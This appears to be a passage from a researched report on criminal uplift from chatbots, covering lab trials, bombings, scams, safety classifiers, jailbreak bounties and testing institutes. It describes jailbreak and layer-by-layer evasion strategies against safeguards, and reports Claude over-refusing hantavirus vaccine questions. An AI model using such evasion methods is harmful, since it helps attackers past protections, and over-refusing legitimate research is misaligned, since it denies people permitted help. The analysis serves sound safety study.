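The effect was modest partly because the models made mistakes that beginners couldn't spot. When participants had to assemble pieces of DNA, the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials. People with AI submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but were no more likely to ask for the right ones. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a manual skill is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

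Participants without AI became more convinced that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced that it did. Experts and experienced forecasters had also overestimated the effect, predicting in a companion survey that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the central tasks.

The trial was easier than a real crime in that participants never had to buy anything or hide what they were doing. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory and chose their materials from a list. The models they used are more than a year old, and newer ones may make fewer of the mistakes that held the beginners back. Hong and colleagues tested laboratory biology, so their figure of 1.42 can't simply be applied to bombs or drugs.

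A smaller laboratory study, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), also compared the internet alone with the internet plus ChatGPT. One more participant completed the work with ChatGPT than without it, a difference too small to show whether ChatGPT helped.

### Tasks done in writing

AI helped beginners much more when they only had to answer questions on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners eight sets of biosecurity questions. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets that allowed the comparison.

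The models often did better alone than when a beginner was using them, so beginners weren't getting all the help available. Even so, the effect was far larger than in the laboratory. A model can supply almost all of a written answer, but in a laboratory someone still has to carry out the instructions. The gains would therefore probably be larger in crimes that consist mostly of writing and planning. But the 4.16 figure is based on accuracy on test questions, so it doesn't directly measure how many more crimes would succeed.

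*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Amazon researchers, tested a model that the company had not yet released. In the study, 527 teams or participants without expert knowledge wrote plans for imaginary attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The chemical part had 137 of them. The comparison group had a search engine, and experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI.

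The researchers called a gain material only if it was statistically significant and amounted to at least 10% of the grading scale. It also had to appear both when people wrote a plan with AI from the beginning and when they used AI to revise one they had written without it. Only the gain for radiological plans met that standard. Amazon says it then strengthened the model's safeguards, and that the model no longer exceeded the threshold when the company tested it again.

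In the chemical part, the researchers found no technical gain over a search engine. People who revised their plans with AI improved the parts that didn't depend on science, and the improvement came close to the threshold. But nobody revised a plan without AI, so some of the improvement may have come from having a second day to think.

The chemical results also show that high-quality answers do not necessarily produce uplift. Experts judged the AI's instruction to be at expert level or better in 69% of the cases they rated, the highest share for any of the four kinds of weapon. Yet the plans of people who used the AI were not measurably better on technical points than those of people with a search engine. Someone who saw only the AI's answers would have concluded that it was dangerous, unaware that its users could have done about as well without it.

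Nobody carried out these plans, so the grades are the experts' estimates of what would have happened. Gupta and colleagues also describe an earlier trial by RAND, a US research organisation, in which 15 teams planned biological attacks, some with AI and some without. RAND found no significant difference between the two groups, but the models it used dated from the summer of 2023.

None of these studies tested conventional explosives, illegal drugs or financial crime. A chemical weapon meant to kill a hundred people may be much harder to make than a drug, and the benefit of a chatbot could be larger or smaller for the easier task.

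### Obstacles outside the chatbot

A bomb maker needs more than instructions. The person also has to obtain materials, which may mean buying from a supplier who can refuse or report the order. They then have to do the practical work, where a mistake may injure them or produce nothing, and do all of this without family, neighbours or police noticing. A drug maker faces much the same obstacles, but usually has to overcome them repeatedly and then find buyers, any of whom could go to the police.

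A simple calculation with invented numbers helps to explain how these obstacles limit uplift. Suppose a would-be attacker has a 90% chance of finding adequate instructions on the internet, a 20% chance of getting the materials, a 30% chance of doing the work correctly and a 50% chance of avoiding detection. If each chance applies to those who have passed the previous stage, the chance of overall success is

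$$0.9\times 0.2\times 0.3\times 0.5=0.027$$

Out of 1,000 people who try, 27 would succeed. If a chatbot always gave them adequate instructions, 30 would succeed. If it instead helped people recognise and correct their mistakes, so that 40% rather than 30% did the work correctly, 36 would succeed.

Much of the disagreement about uplift is over which of these figures a chatbot changes. If it only supplies information, it can't add much to what is already easy to find. If it can guide someone through the work, it may add more, though most people would still be unable to get the materials or would be caught. A jailbroken chatbot that gives wrong answers could even lower the chance of success.

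Money launderers need accounts to move the money through, but banks check customers' identities and look for unusual transactions. They may also need accomplices to hold accounts or run businesses, and an accomplice can steal the money or talk to the police. A chatbot can explain how a financial system works and write convincing text, but it can't supply a trustworthy accomplice or tell them how a particular bank will respond.

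### Las Vegas and Palm Springs

On 1 January 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army soldier, shot himself in a Tesla Cybertruck just before it exploded outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. Seven people suffered minor injuries. Police said he had used ChatGPT in planning the attack. MPR News' *Man who exploded Cybertruck in Las Vegas used ChatGPT in planning* (2025) reports that Sheriff Kevin McMahill called the use of generative AI a "game-changer" and said this was the first US case he knew of in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a particular device.

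The police published some of Livelsberger's questions, which were about explosives and where he could legally buy what he wanted. OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given him information that was already on the internet and had warned him against harmful or illegal activity. In *Las Vegas police release ChatGPT logs from the suspect*, Lawler found that ChatGPT still answered the questions about a week after the explosion, and thought that most ordinary searches would have found the same information. Livelsberger therefore probably didn't need a jailbreak, although the statements from the police and OpenAI in these reports don't address this.

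The published questions do not fully support McMahill's description. Livelsberger clearly looked for help, but investigators did not yet know what had set off the explosion, so they could not trace it to anything ChatGPT had told him. He also belonged to the Army's special forces and may have known more about explosives than the beginners in uplift trials know about biology. Atkinson (2025) reported in *Was AI a catalyst in the Cybertruck explosion?* that experts disagreed about whether ChatGPT's role should cause concern.

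Guy Bartkus, who detonated a car bomb at a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, on 17 May 2025, had help from another person. The explosion killed him and injured others. In January, he had used an AI chat application to research how to make powerful explosions, according to the US Department of Justice's *Washington State Man Arrested on Federal Charges Alleging He Provided Material Support*. The department did not name the application or mention a jailbreak.

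Three days after that research, a man who shared Bartkus's views came to stay with him, and the two ran experiments in a garage. Prosecutors allege that the man had already sent Bartkus about 180 pounds of a chemical that people can use to make explosives, and that he paid for another 90 pounds in the days before the attack. OPB's *Seattle man charged with supplying explosive chemicals to bomber of Palm Springs* (2025) reports that investigators could not determine conclusively whether the bomb contained that chemical.

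If the allegations are true, the visitor supplied materials and company that no chatbot could have provided. The AI application may have helped Bartkus choose or improve a method, but investigators would need to compare its answers with the device to know. Even then, they could not easily tell what he would have done with a search engine instead.

### Why fraudsters rarely need a jailbreak

There is much more evidence of chatbot use in fraud, mostly from OpenAI. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a network, very likely based in Cambodia, that ran a fake dating service aimed at young Indonesian men. The scammers posted advertisements containing text from ChatGPT, and a chatbot posing as a receptionist greeted the men who responded. Human operators then used ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed the victims for larger and larger payments.

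The network also used ChatGPT for office work, such as analysing its accounts and translating between Chinese-speaking supervisors and Indonesian-speaking workers. A few people asked for tax advice and gave their occupation as "scammer". OpenAI believes the operation was likely defrauding hundreds of people a month. The scammers' messages suggested an income of thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this.

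OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes another Cambodian network, which the company banned earlier in 2026. The network's members invented romantic partners, investment experts and police officers, and generated images of forged passports and legal notices. They may have been in contact with hundreds of targets.

OpenAI mentions no jailbreaks in its accounts of these scams, and the scammers would seldom have needed any. A chatbot has no obvious reason to refuse to translate a love letter or write an advertisement for a dating service. Such requests become suspicious only when someone can see how the user is using the results, so companies look for patterns across many conversations and accounts. A model that generates jailbreaks would add little to a crime that relies mostly on requests a chatbot would grant anyway.

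Chatbots can increase fraud without making any single attempt more convincing. Suppose a scammer who writes to 100 people a day finds one victim. If a chatbot's translations and ready-made replies let the scammer write to 300, there will be three victims a day, although the chance of deceiving each person is still 1%. A trial that measured only success per attempt would find no uplift. A bomber usually makes one attempt, so this effect matters much less for bombings.

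Jack Stubbs, who investigates scam networks at OpenAI, says most scammers use AI to carry out old tricks more efficiently, not to invent new ones. OpenAI also found that AI-generated content alone did not seem to determine whether an operation reached many people. In the fake dating scam, targeted advertising appears to have been a key reason people responded.

OpenAI has an interest in playing down its product's contribution, but its explanation is plausible because romance scams are much older than chatbots. CNA's *Four days to make victims fall in love* (2026) describes a larger change. It reports an investigation that found that American technology, including but not limited to AI, is powering a "revolution" in the scam industry. Neither account compares scammers who used AI with similar scammers who had none. OpenAI also says that many people use its models to protect themselves by checking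 whether a message is a scam.

Chatbots probably help money launderers less than they help fraudsters. Some of the work is writing and planning, and AI helped the beginners in Zhang's study a great deal with such tasks. But a launderer can't make thousands of attempts as a scammer can, because each one may require a real account, and a failed attempt can lead the bank to freeze the money or report the customer. A chatbot could therefore greatly improve the plan but barely change the chance of getting past the bank. The Cambodian networks needed to receive and move their victims' payments, but OpenAI does not describe them using ChatGPT to hide where the money came from.

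### Has anyone used an attacker model to commit a crime?

None of the reports about Las Vegas, Palm Springs or these scam networks describes a criminal using one model to write jailbreaks for another. Someone who gets useful answers by asking openly doesn't need a second model to write jailbreaks.

Public cases are not a representative sample, however. OpenAI can see what people do with its own products, and the police learned of Livelsberger's questions because he used a service that left records they could find. A criminal who ran an attacker model on a private computer would leave fewer traces. The company running the target chatbot would see only the messages it received, and might not be able to tell whether a person or a model wrote them.

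Even if a criminal used an attacker model, investigators would still have to establish how much it helped. OpenAI describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user's later messages suggested that the campaign went ahead without its help. A jailbreak might have made the planning easier, but the user apparently did not need one.

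### Does it matter that the information is already public?

After Las Vegas, OpenAI argued in its defence that ChatGPT had given Livelsberger no information he couldn't have found elsewhere. If so, a refusal would only have sent him to a search engine. The chemical results from Amazon's study partly support this, since people with a search engine wrote plans that were technically about as good.

The opposing argument is that the main protection was the difficulty of using the information, not its secrecy. The relevant facts may be scattered over many sources, some of them wrong, and a beginner may not know which apply. Gupta and colleagues warn that a model could reduce the time, skill and judgment needed to turn such information into a coherent plan. Unlike a web page, it can also adapt its advice to the user's circumstances and answer questions when something goes wrong. GAO likewise put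 more emphasis on how quickly a model can provide information than on whether that information is secret.

Speed matters because preparation exposes people to discovery. Suppose a would-be attacker has a 2% chance of being noticed on each day of preparation. Over 30 days, the chance of remaining unnoticed is about 55%:

$$0.98^{30}\approx 0.55$$

If a chatbot cut the preparation to 10 days, the chance would rise to about 82%. The attacker would also have less time to reconsider. But a chatbot can shorten only the parts of the work that depend on information. Nearly four months passed between Bartkus's research with the AI application and the bombing, so slow access to information probably did not cause the delay.

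Hong's trial partly supports the argument about troubleshooting, because people with AI got further through most of the laboratory work and finished one task sooner. But many of them received wrong advice and could not tell. Uplift may therefore be greatest for people who know enough to question a chatbot's answer but not enough to work without it. Hong and colleagues found no link between prior experience and the benefit of AI on the cell-growing task, but nearly all of their participants were beginners. Amazon's study also excluded people with more than limited training, so neither trial could test the idea properly.

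## Which defences hold against an attacker that adapts?

No known defence stops every attacker who adapts. The best ones increase the time an expert needs to find a jailbreak from minutes to hours, but they mostly cover questions about weapons of mass destruction. Defences are weaker for questions about ordinary explosives, drugs and money laundering.

### Safety training and partial answers

Safety training adds little to the cost of each answer and stops most people who ask openly for something harmful. It does much worse against experienced attackers. Anthropic tried 10,000 jailbreaks, including many of the most effective ones known, on a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected only by its safety training, and the model blocked 14% of them.

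Safeguards fail partly because a model's safety training doesn't include examples of every unusual style of request. Italian researchers got past the safeguards of 31 AI systems by changing how they worded their requests, according to *Why AI safety controls are not very effective*, a 2026 New York Times article in The Spokesman-Review. Adversarial training supplies more examples, but it helped GPT-5.6 much less against jailbreaks than against prompt injection.

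Developers can also train a model to give the harmless part of an answer instead of refusing. If someone asks which cleaning products react dangerously and in what amounts, the model can list the ones to keep apart and describe what to do after breathing the fumes, but leave out the amounts. An honest user gets what they need, and the answer doesn't depend on a guess about who is asking. But several acceptable answers can add up to a harmful one, as they may have done in GAO's tests.

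### Turning a written list into a classifier

A safeguard classifier can be smaller than the chatbot it protects, and a developer can retrain it without changing the chatbot. Anthropic's version starts from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what the chatbot may and may not help with. In Anthropic's simplest example, the list allows recipes for mustard but not mustard gas. The list for chemical weapons permits explanations of high-school chemistry but forbids help with acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals.

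The list was far too short to train a classifier on, so Anthropic used other models to expand it. A model without safety training wrote questions on every topic in the list, with both harmful and harmless answers, because an ordinary chatbot would have refused to write much of this. Another model removed any remaining refusals. Anthropic then made more examples by paraphrasing these, translating them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. It also prompted a model to invent new attacks, so a jailbreak generator helped to train the defence. Finally, it added harmless questions from contractors to teach the classifier what to allow.

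The 2025 system had two classifiers. One read the user's message. The other read the answer while the chatbot was writing it, and after each token (a word or part of a word) estimated the probability that the complete answer would be harmful. It stopped the chatbot at the first token *t* for which

$$P(\text{harmful}\mid w_1,\ldots,w_t)>\tau$$

where the *w*s are the tokens so far and *τ* is a threshold that the developer chooses. A lower threshold catches more attacks but interrupts more honest conversations.

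### What the 2025 classifiers stopped

Anthropic first offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could find a universal jailbreak for a prototype. It worries most about universal jailbreaks because a beginner making a weapon would need reliable help with many steps. According to Anthropic, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours on ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and none of them found one. The most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six of the ten. One apparent success depended on a programming error that let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

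The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's public service, which made it useless as a product. Anthropic built a second version that refused far less. In a test on the 10,000 jailbreaks, it cut their success rate from 86% to 4.4%. Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, which could be chance. The classifiers required 23.7% more computing.

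The classifiers blocked more than 95% of those 10,000 jailbreaks, but the set was fixed. Some attacks used techniques that the classifiers had not trained on, yet nobody could change an attack after seeing it fail. In February 2025, Anthropic let the public try to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons, and participants could adapt their attacks as they went. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours on it over one week. Nobody got through all eight questions in the first five days, but then four participants did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

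The challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automatic grader told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a criminal would have to try the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could have updated them on a public service.

### The 2026 version

The first classifiers checked questions and answers separately, and attackers exploited this by making each look harmless on its own. In January 2026, Anthropic described a successor built around an "exchange classifier", which checks the answer together with the question. This was harder to evade but needed 50% more computing power, so Anthropic put less demanding checks in front of it.

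In the final design, the first check is a probe, a simple calculation on the numbers that the chatbot produces internally as it writes. It costs almost nothing because the chatbot has to compute those numbers anyway. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to the exchange classifier, and the system then bases its decision on a weighted sum of the two scores:

$$z=0.55\,z_{\text{probe}}+0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

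The table compares the stages of this work. A serious weakness is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | Computing cost of the safeguards (previous generation = 100) | Serious weaknesses found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
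| Exchange classifier alone | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The reduction in computing is the firmest result. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* puts the extra computing at about 1%, which removes one of the main reasons for a company not to use such a system. Anthropic also claims in the announcement that refusals fell by 87%, but that figure compares a rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. Refusals fell by about a third compared with the previous generation in the table.

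The improvement in security is less certain because the testers found so few serious weaknesses. If the final system had been exactly as weak as the previous generation, one would have expected about 3.7 weaknesses in 198,000 attempts. The chance of finding one or none would then have been

$$e^{-3.7}(1+3.7)\approx 0.12$$

If the new design were no safer, a result this good would still happen by chance about one time in eight. The calculation assumes that every attempt was equally skilled, but skill varied.

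Nobody in Anthropic's bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the final system. But experts outside the programme found some for the two-stage version without a probe, using automated tools and a lot of effort. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

Attacks that get past the classifiers can also make the model's answers less accurate. Anthropic applied two attacks of the kind that had beaten the previous generation of classifiers to difficult but harmless science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% correctly, but only 49% under one attack and 32.3% under the other. Anthropic worries about the gap between the two attacks, because an attacker who keeps looking may find one that reduces accuracy less.

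### Why most alarms are false

Even a very accurate filter raises mostly false alarms when real attacks are rare. Suppose that a chatbot receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are malicious, and that a filter catches 95% of the malicious requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. It will flag 95 malicious requests and about 10,000 innocent ones. The share of flags that are right is

$$\frac{95}{95+10{,}000}\approx 0.9\%$$

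For half the flags to be right, the filter would have to make about a hundred times fewer mistakes on innocent requests.

How much false alarms matter depends on what happens after a flag. If the chatbot only withholds one answer, 10,000 false alarms in 10 million requests may be tolerable. If the company closed an account after every flag, it would punish about a hundred innocent people for each guilty one. Having staff read every flagged conversation would be fairer but slow, because at five minutes each they would need more than 800 hours to find the 95 correct flags.

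Passing suspicious requests to a second check eases the problem, because the first check can then be oversensitive without the system refusing everything it flags. At the rates Anthropic reports for its 2026 system, the probe would send 550,000 of 10 million requests to the exchange classifier, and the system would refuse 5,000.

### Why layers add less than multiplication suggests

If one filter misses 10% of attacks and a second also misses 10%, it is tempting to conclude that only 1% get past both. The correct calculation is

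$$P(\text{both miss})=P(\text{first misses})\times P(\text{second misses}\mid\text{first missed})$$

The two filters must fail for unrelated reasons for the second to miss only 10% of the attacks that beat the first. Filters trained on similar examples tend to miss the same attacks. If the second filter misses half of the attacks that beat the first, 5% of all attacks get through both.

Layering safeguards can still help a great deal. Anthropic tested a sample of attacks from its first bounty programme, adding one safeguard at a time.

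| Protection | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | about 16% |
| Safety training | about 14% |
| Safety training and a classifier on the user's message | 2% |
| Safety training and classifiers on both message and answer | 0.5% |

The first figure is low because participants had often changed their questions so much to avoid the classifiers that even an unprotected model gave little harmful detail. In 2026, Anthropic combined safeguards that make different mistakes so that each layer would add more protection. It paired the probe with a classifier. Their scores agreed less closely than those of two classifiers, and the pair stopped more attacks than two classifiers did.

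Layered defences give less protection against an adaptive attacker who can tell which layer blocked each attempt. If three layers each stop 90% of attempts, for unrelated reasons, an attacker who learns only whether an attempt got past all three will need about 1,000 tries on average. If each refusal also reveals which layer caused it, and progress against one layer carries over to the next, the attacker can work on one layer at a time and will need about 30 tries, or 10 for each layer. Real attackers usually need a number between these two, because a change that gets past one layer may make the attempt more obvious to another.

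A universal jailbreak gets past all of Anthropic's layers of defence together and keeps working for later questions. An Anthropic spokesperson told the New York Times, in an article carried by The Spokesman-Review, that "Bypassing one doesn't bypass the others," which fairly describes how the company builds those layers.

The same problem affects an illustrative calculation by Anthropic. It assumes that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer about each step of a process. The chance of getting all the answers for a ten-step process would then be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%. Anthropic acknowledges that the steps may not be independent. Someone with a universal jailbreak would get most of the answers, and someone without one might fail on the same hard steps every time.

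### How long do experts need?

How long skilled testers take to break a defence is a better measure of its strength than the share of a fixed set of attacks it blocks, because testers can adapt. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the AI Security Institute broke the safeguards of every leading model it tested. The institute needed about five hours to get help with biological misuse and 10 minutes to get other harmful content.

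The time needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to seven hours within six months. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* likewise found that one model took 40 times as much expert effort to break as another released six months earlier, though only for certain kinds of request. Davies attributes the gains to engineering work, because differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the differences in models' resistance to jailbreaks.

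The institute's team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest version of ChatGPT, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). In another test, the team used an algorithm to send thousands of prompts to an unnamed chatbot until the chatbot gave instructions for making a lethal mixture at home.

A beginner would probably need much longer than these experts to find a jailbreak, but could instead use one that someone else has published or have an attacker model search for one.

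### Which subjects do the strongest classifiers cover?

Anthropic's bounty programmes and public challenge all concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic (2025) described the protections it introduced with Claude Opus 4 as "narrowly focused" on certain tasks related to such weapons. Its published results therefore provide little evidence of how well Claude would refuse to explain an ordinary explosive, a methamphetamine recipe or a laundering scheme. The "Schedule 1 chemicals" in the company's example of forbidden help are chemical weapons and their ingredients on an international list, though readers could confuse the term with the American "Schedule I", which refers to illegal drugs.

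Davies reports that experts need five hours to get past safeguards against biological misuse and 10 minutes to get other harmful content. He gives no separate time for drugs, but a drug question more likely belongs in the second group. Cisco's tests of 15 models showed that protection is uneven even for biological questions.

Anthropic says the technique can be adapted to any topic, so the narrow coverage is a choice. Mass-casualty weapons are the most serious danger, and few customers have a good reason to ask how to make them. A classifier for money laundering would have to separate criminals from bank staff, accountants, journalists and novelists, who ask similar questions far more often. It would either raise many more false alarms or let more harmful requests through.

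### Patching and watching accounts

Rapid patching means fixing a weakness soon after someone finds it. Anthropic suggests watching for users who repeatedly set off its classifiers, studying their methods and updating the classifiers if those users have found a gap. Because the training data is generated from a written list, the company can change the list and generate new examples quickly.

A company can patch only the jailbreaks it knows about, and The Spokesman-Review reports that some people keep new ones to themselves for this reason. A patch also comes too late to stop someone who needs a single answer, although it can disrupt a criminal who needs the same jailbreak to work every day.

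Companies leave some gaps open on purpose. In spring 2026, the security firm LayerX told Anthropic that Claude would attack a computer network for users who claimed a legitimate purpose. The gap was still open weeks later. Closing it might have stopped criminals, but it might also have stopped companies from testing their own defences.

Account monitoring covers more subjects than the strongest classifiers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes misuse the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including fraud and conventional weapons. Monitoring can also use information that isn't available to a classifier, such as where a customer connects from and what they asked last month.

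Five of the cases concerned biology. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic says Claude thwarted bioweapon research from state-sponsored actors* describes one in which a request for help with research on dangerous viruses at first raised no alarm. Anthropic noticed the account because it came through a reseller and had a randomly generated name. In another case, people whose accounts Anthropic had banned repeatedly tried to return through services that keep no records of conversations.

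Anthropic could not be sure what these users intended, because the same research can lead to a vaccine or a weapon. Common Dreams, citing NBC News, reports that the company suspected each of the five groups of having links to a government or military in a banned country, hiding its identity and location, or both. Hiding one's location is suspicious but doesn't show that someone is making a weapon.

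A company can reduce mistakes by waiting for several flags before acting against a customer. Suppose an honest customer sends 100 requests a month and the filter in the earlier example wrongly flags 0.1% of them at random. About 10% of such customers will get at least one flag in a month, but only about 0.015% will get three or more. But real false alarms aren't random. A virologist may set off a biology filter every day, and would look more suspicious by this method than a criminal who asked one careful question.

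Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* records 52,000 appeals against bans in the second half of 2025, of which 1,700 (about 3%) succeeded. This percentage doesn't measure how many bans were wrongful, because some people with a good case won't have appealed, some appeals will have come from people who were rightly banned, and Anthropic judged the appeals itself.

Identity checks could help specialists by letting a company relax its safeguards for people whose work it has confirmed. Anthropic and OpenAI went further in spring 2026 and limited their most capable hacking models to selected organisations, according to The Spokesman-Review. This disadvantages people who work alone or for an institution the company doesn't know. A company also can't tell from an identity check whether a confirmed researcher has lent out their account or lost control of it.

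### Who is refused by mistake?

In May 2026, hantavirus broke out on a cruise ship, the MV Hondius (Stobbe, 2026, *As hantavirus outbreak unfolds, the CDC is missing in action, experts say*). That month, users complained in an online discussion, *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, that Claude was blocking questions about the disease. One wrote that questions about the virus itself were fine, but that the chat was flagged as soon as they asked about developing a vaccine. These comments are anonymous and unverified. If they are accurate, the safeguard interfered with legitimate questions when people had most reason to ask them.

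Anthropic applies strict limits to dangerous biology even if they block some legitimate questions, according to Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*. By September 2026 it had tightened the limits on such research in its latest models, WDBO reports.

A chatbot with a low average refusal rate can still refuse a few people often. If it refuses 0.05% of 10 million requests, it refuses 5,000. Hardly anyone would notice these if they were spread evenly, but if they all fell on 50,000 requests about infectious disease, one in ten of those requests would be refused. Anthropic found that its 2025 classifiers added more refusals for questions about chemistry than for general traffic, and reported in its 2026 paper that the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the classifiers it was compared with.

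### What remains possible for open-weight models?

Most of these defences don't apply to an open-weight model that someone runs privately, and the developer can't patch copies that people already have. Davies found open-weight models 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones. The Spokesman-Review reports that removing the refusals altogether used to take expertise, but now takes very little effort with free software.

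Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is the main defence that can survive an attacker who removes a model's refusals, because the model never learned the material. Some developers of biological models, which learn from DNA sequences instead of ordinary text, have left out data on viruses. But Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) points out that others can train the model further on the missing data if it is still on the web. That takes more skill than removing refusals, so filtering the data would do more to stop a beginner than a laboratory.

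The evidence from biological models on filtering training data may not carry over to chatbots. A chatbot could still read a filtered document if the user pasted it into the conversation. It might also use general chemistry to work out some of what the developer removed, and no developer could remove general chemistry without ruining the model for students. Filtering is probably most useful for narrow, technical subjects. It is poorly suited to money laundering, since compliance officers need the same knowledge.

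A developer can also test a model with its refusals removed before deciding whether to publish it. Companies that run open-weight models for customers can add classifiers and monitor accounts. This protects their service but does not affect copies that people run privately.

Even strong defences on one chatbot achieve less when users can switch to another model. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that one of the platforms Anthropic blocked in its biology cases automatically sent rejected prompts to another AI model. Honest users also switch models, but by hand. *When AI safety blocks vaccine research* describes how a researcher turned to the Chinese model DeepSeek, which helped to design parts of a vaccine. The researcher asked what the first model's safeguard had achieved, which in that case was little.

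## Who should test chatbots, and how much should testers publish?

Developers know their own chatbots best but have the strongest reason to play down a bad result, so outsiders need to test them too. Most outside testers need the developer's permission, and those who don't, such as GAO's investigators, see only what a customer sees. The most defensible practice is for testers to publish what failed and how they established it, but to show working jailbreaks only to people who can fix the fault or check the finding.

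### What each kind of tester can see

| Tester | Access | What it is well placed to find | Conflict of interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The bare model, every safeguard and records of use | Weaknesses before release, and which safeguard failed | It sells the product and chooses which results to publish |
| Contracted experts | Whatever the contract allows, often before release | Dangers that only a specialist would recognise | The company they are testing pays them |
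| A government institute | Early versions, if the developer agrees | Threats to national security, and differences between companies | It needs the companies' goodwill and answers to politicians |
| A covert auditor | The public product, as an ordinary customer | What a malicious customer could get with all safeguards running | Whoever requested the audit may want a striking result |
| The public, through bug bounties | The version and questions that the company selects | Unusual attacks that the company's own staff missed | The company sets the rules and the prizes |

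A developer can test a model before anyone outside has used it, but may not want to spend much on testing. GAO noted in its 2025 overview of malicious use that developers' incentives mainly favour better performance over security.

Contracted experts can supply knowledge that a developer lacks. An OpenAI spokesperson, responding to the GAO tests, said the company tests its safeguards internally and with external experts, according to Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026). But AI companies can limit outside evaluators' access or do without them, according to Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Evaluators who hope for another contract may also hesitate to embarrass the client. It would help to agree before testing starts on what the evaluators may publish, so that the company cannot change the terms after seeing the results.

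Rival developers can test each other's models, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025. They have the expertise and no reason to flatter each other's products, though each could gain from making the other look careless.

A company can't prepare for a covert audit. If GAO had announced its tests, a company could have watched the auditors' accounts more closely than those of ordinary customers. But secrecy also means the auditors have to guess what happened inside the system. GAO has no chatbot to sell, but Senator Hassan, who requested the tests, wants Congress to pass AI safety legislation, and a reassuring result would have helped her less.

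Bug bounties attract people with many different approaches, but those people look only for the problems the company will pay them to find. A bounty for questions about chemical weapons won't reveal much about money laundering. Governments could also sponsor contests. According to Senator Hassan's office, she and Senator Jim Banks have proposed competitions that would reward breakthroughs in AI security and in understanding how advanced models make decisions.

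### The British and American institutes

The UK AI Security Institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before their release, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). The institute has no legal power to make a company hand over a model, so its access depends on voluntary agreements. In September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked leading American companies to withhold new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them.

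Cavanaugh and Camilleri write that the institute regained access after 17 days. On 12 October, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said it was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that ministers had never confirmed a general loss of access. In September, however, the institute had said that Anthropic was giving no organisation outside the United States access to its Mythos 5.1 model. Narayan was confident that testing would continue but acknowledged that a country relying on someone else's technology can't assume any arrangement will last.

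Money is less of a problem for the British institute. The government announced an extra £120 million for it in October, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. Its American counterpart has about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget. Formerly the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American body is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The new name includes "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for AI.

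The Associated Press reported in November that CAISI had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research on AI safety. In April, a new director lost the job within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. Two anonymous former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its own offices, although the centre is part of the Commerce Department.

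Critics fear officials could change or suppress findings that displease the technology industry. Supporters of the move think closer ties to the president could give the centre more influence and possibly more money. Both could be right, but if the centre publishes no findings, outsiders can't tell whether political pressure has changed any.

CAISSI still helps test chatbots. In October, Scale AI released DualChem, a benchmark of 600 chemistry questions developed with the centre. The answers have both legitimate and harmful uses, whereas most earlier tests used openly harmful requests. About 30 leading models answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67%. Models usually answered a question even when they recognised that it could have a harmful use, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Madhu Sehwag, who led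 the research at Scale, found this the most surprising result. Answering isn't necessarily a failure, since many people who ask such questions are students or chemists. But she said that the models' willingness to answer also did not rise with the benefits or fall with the risks.

### What GAO published and what it withheld

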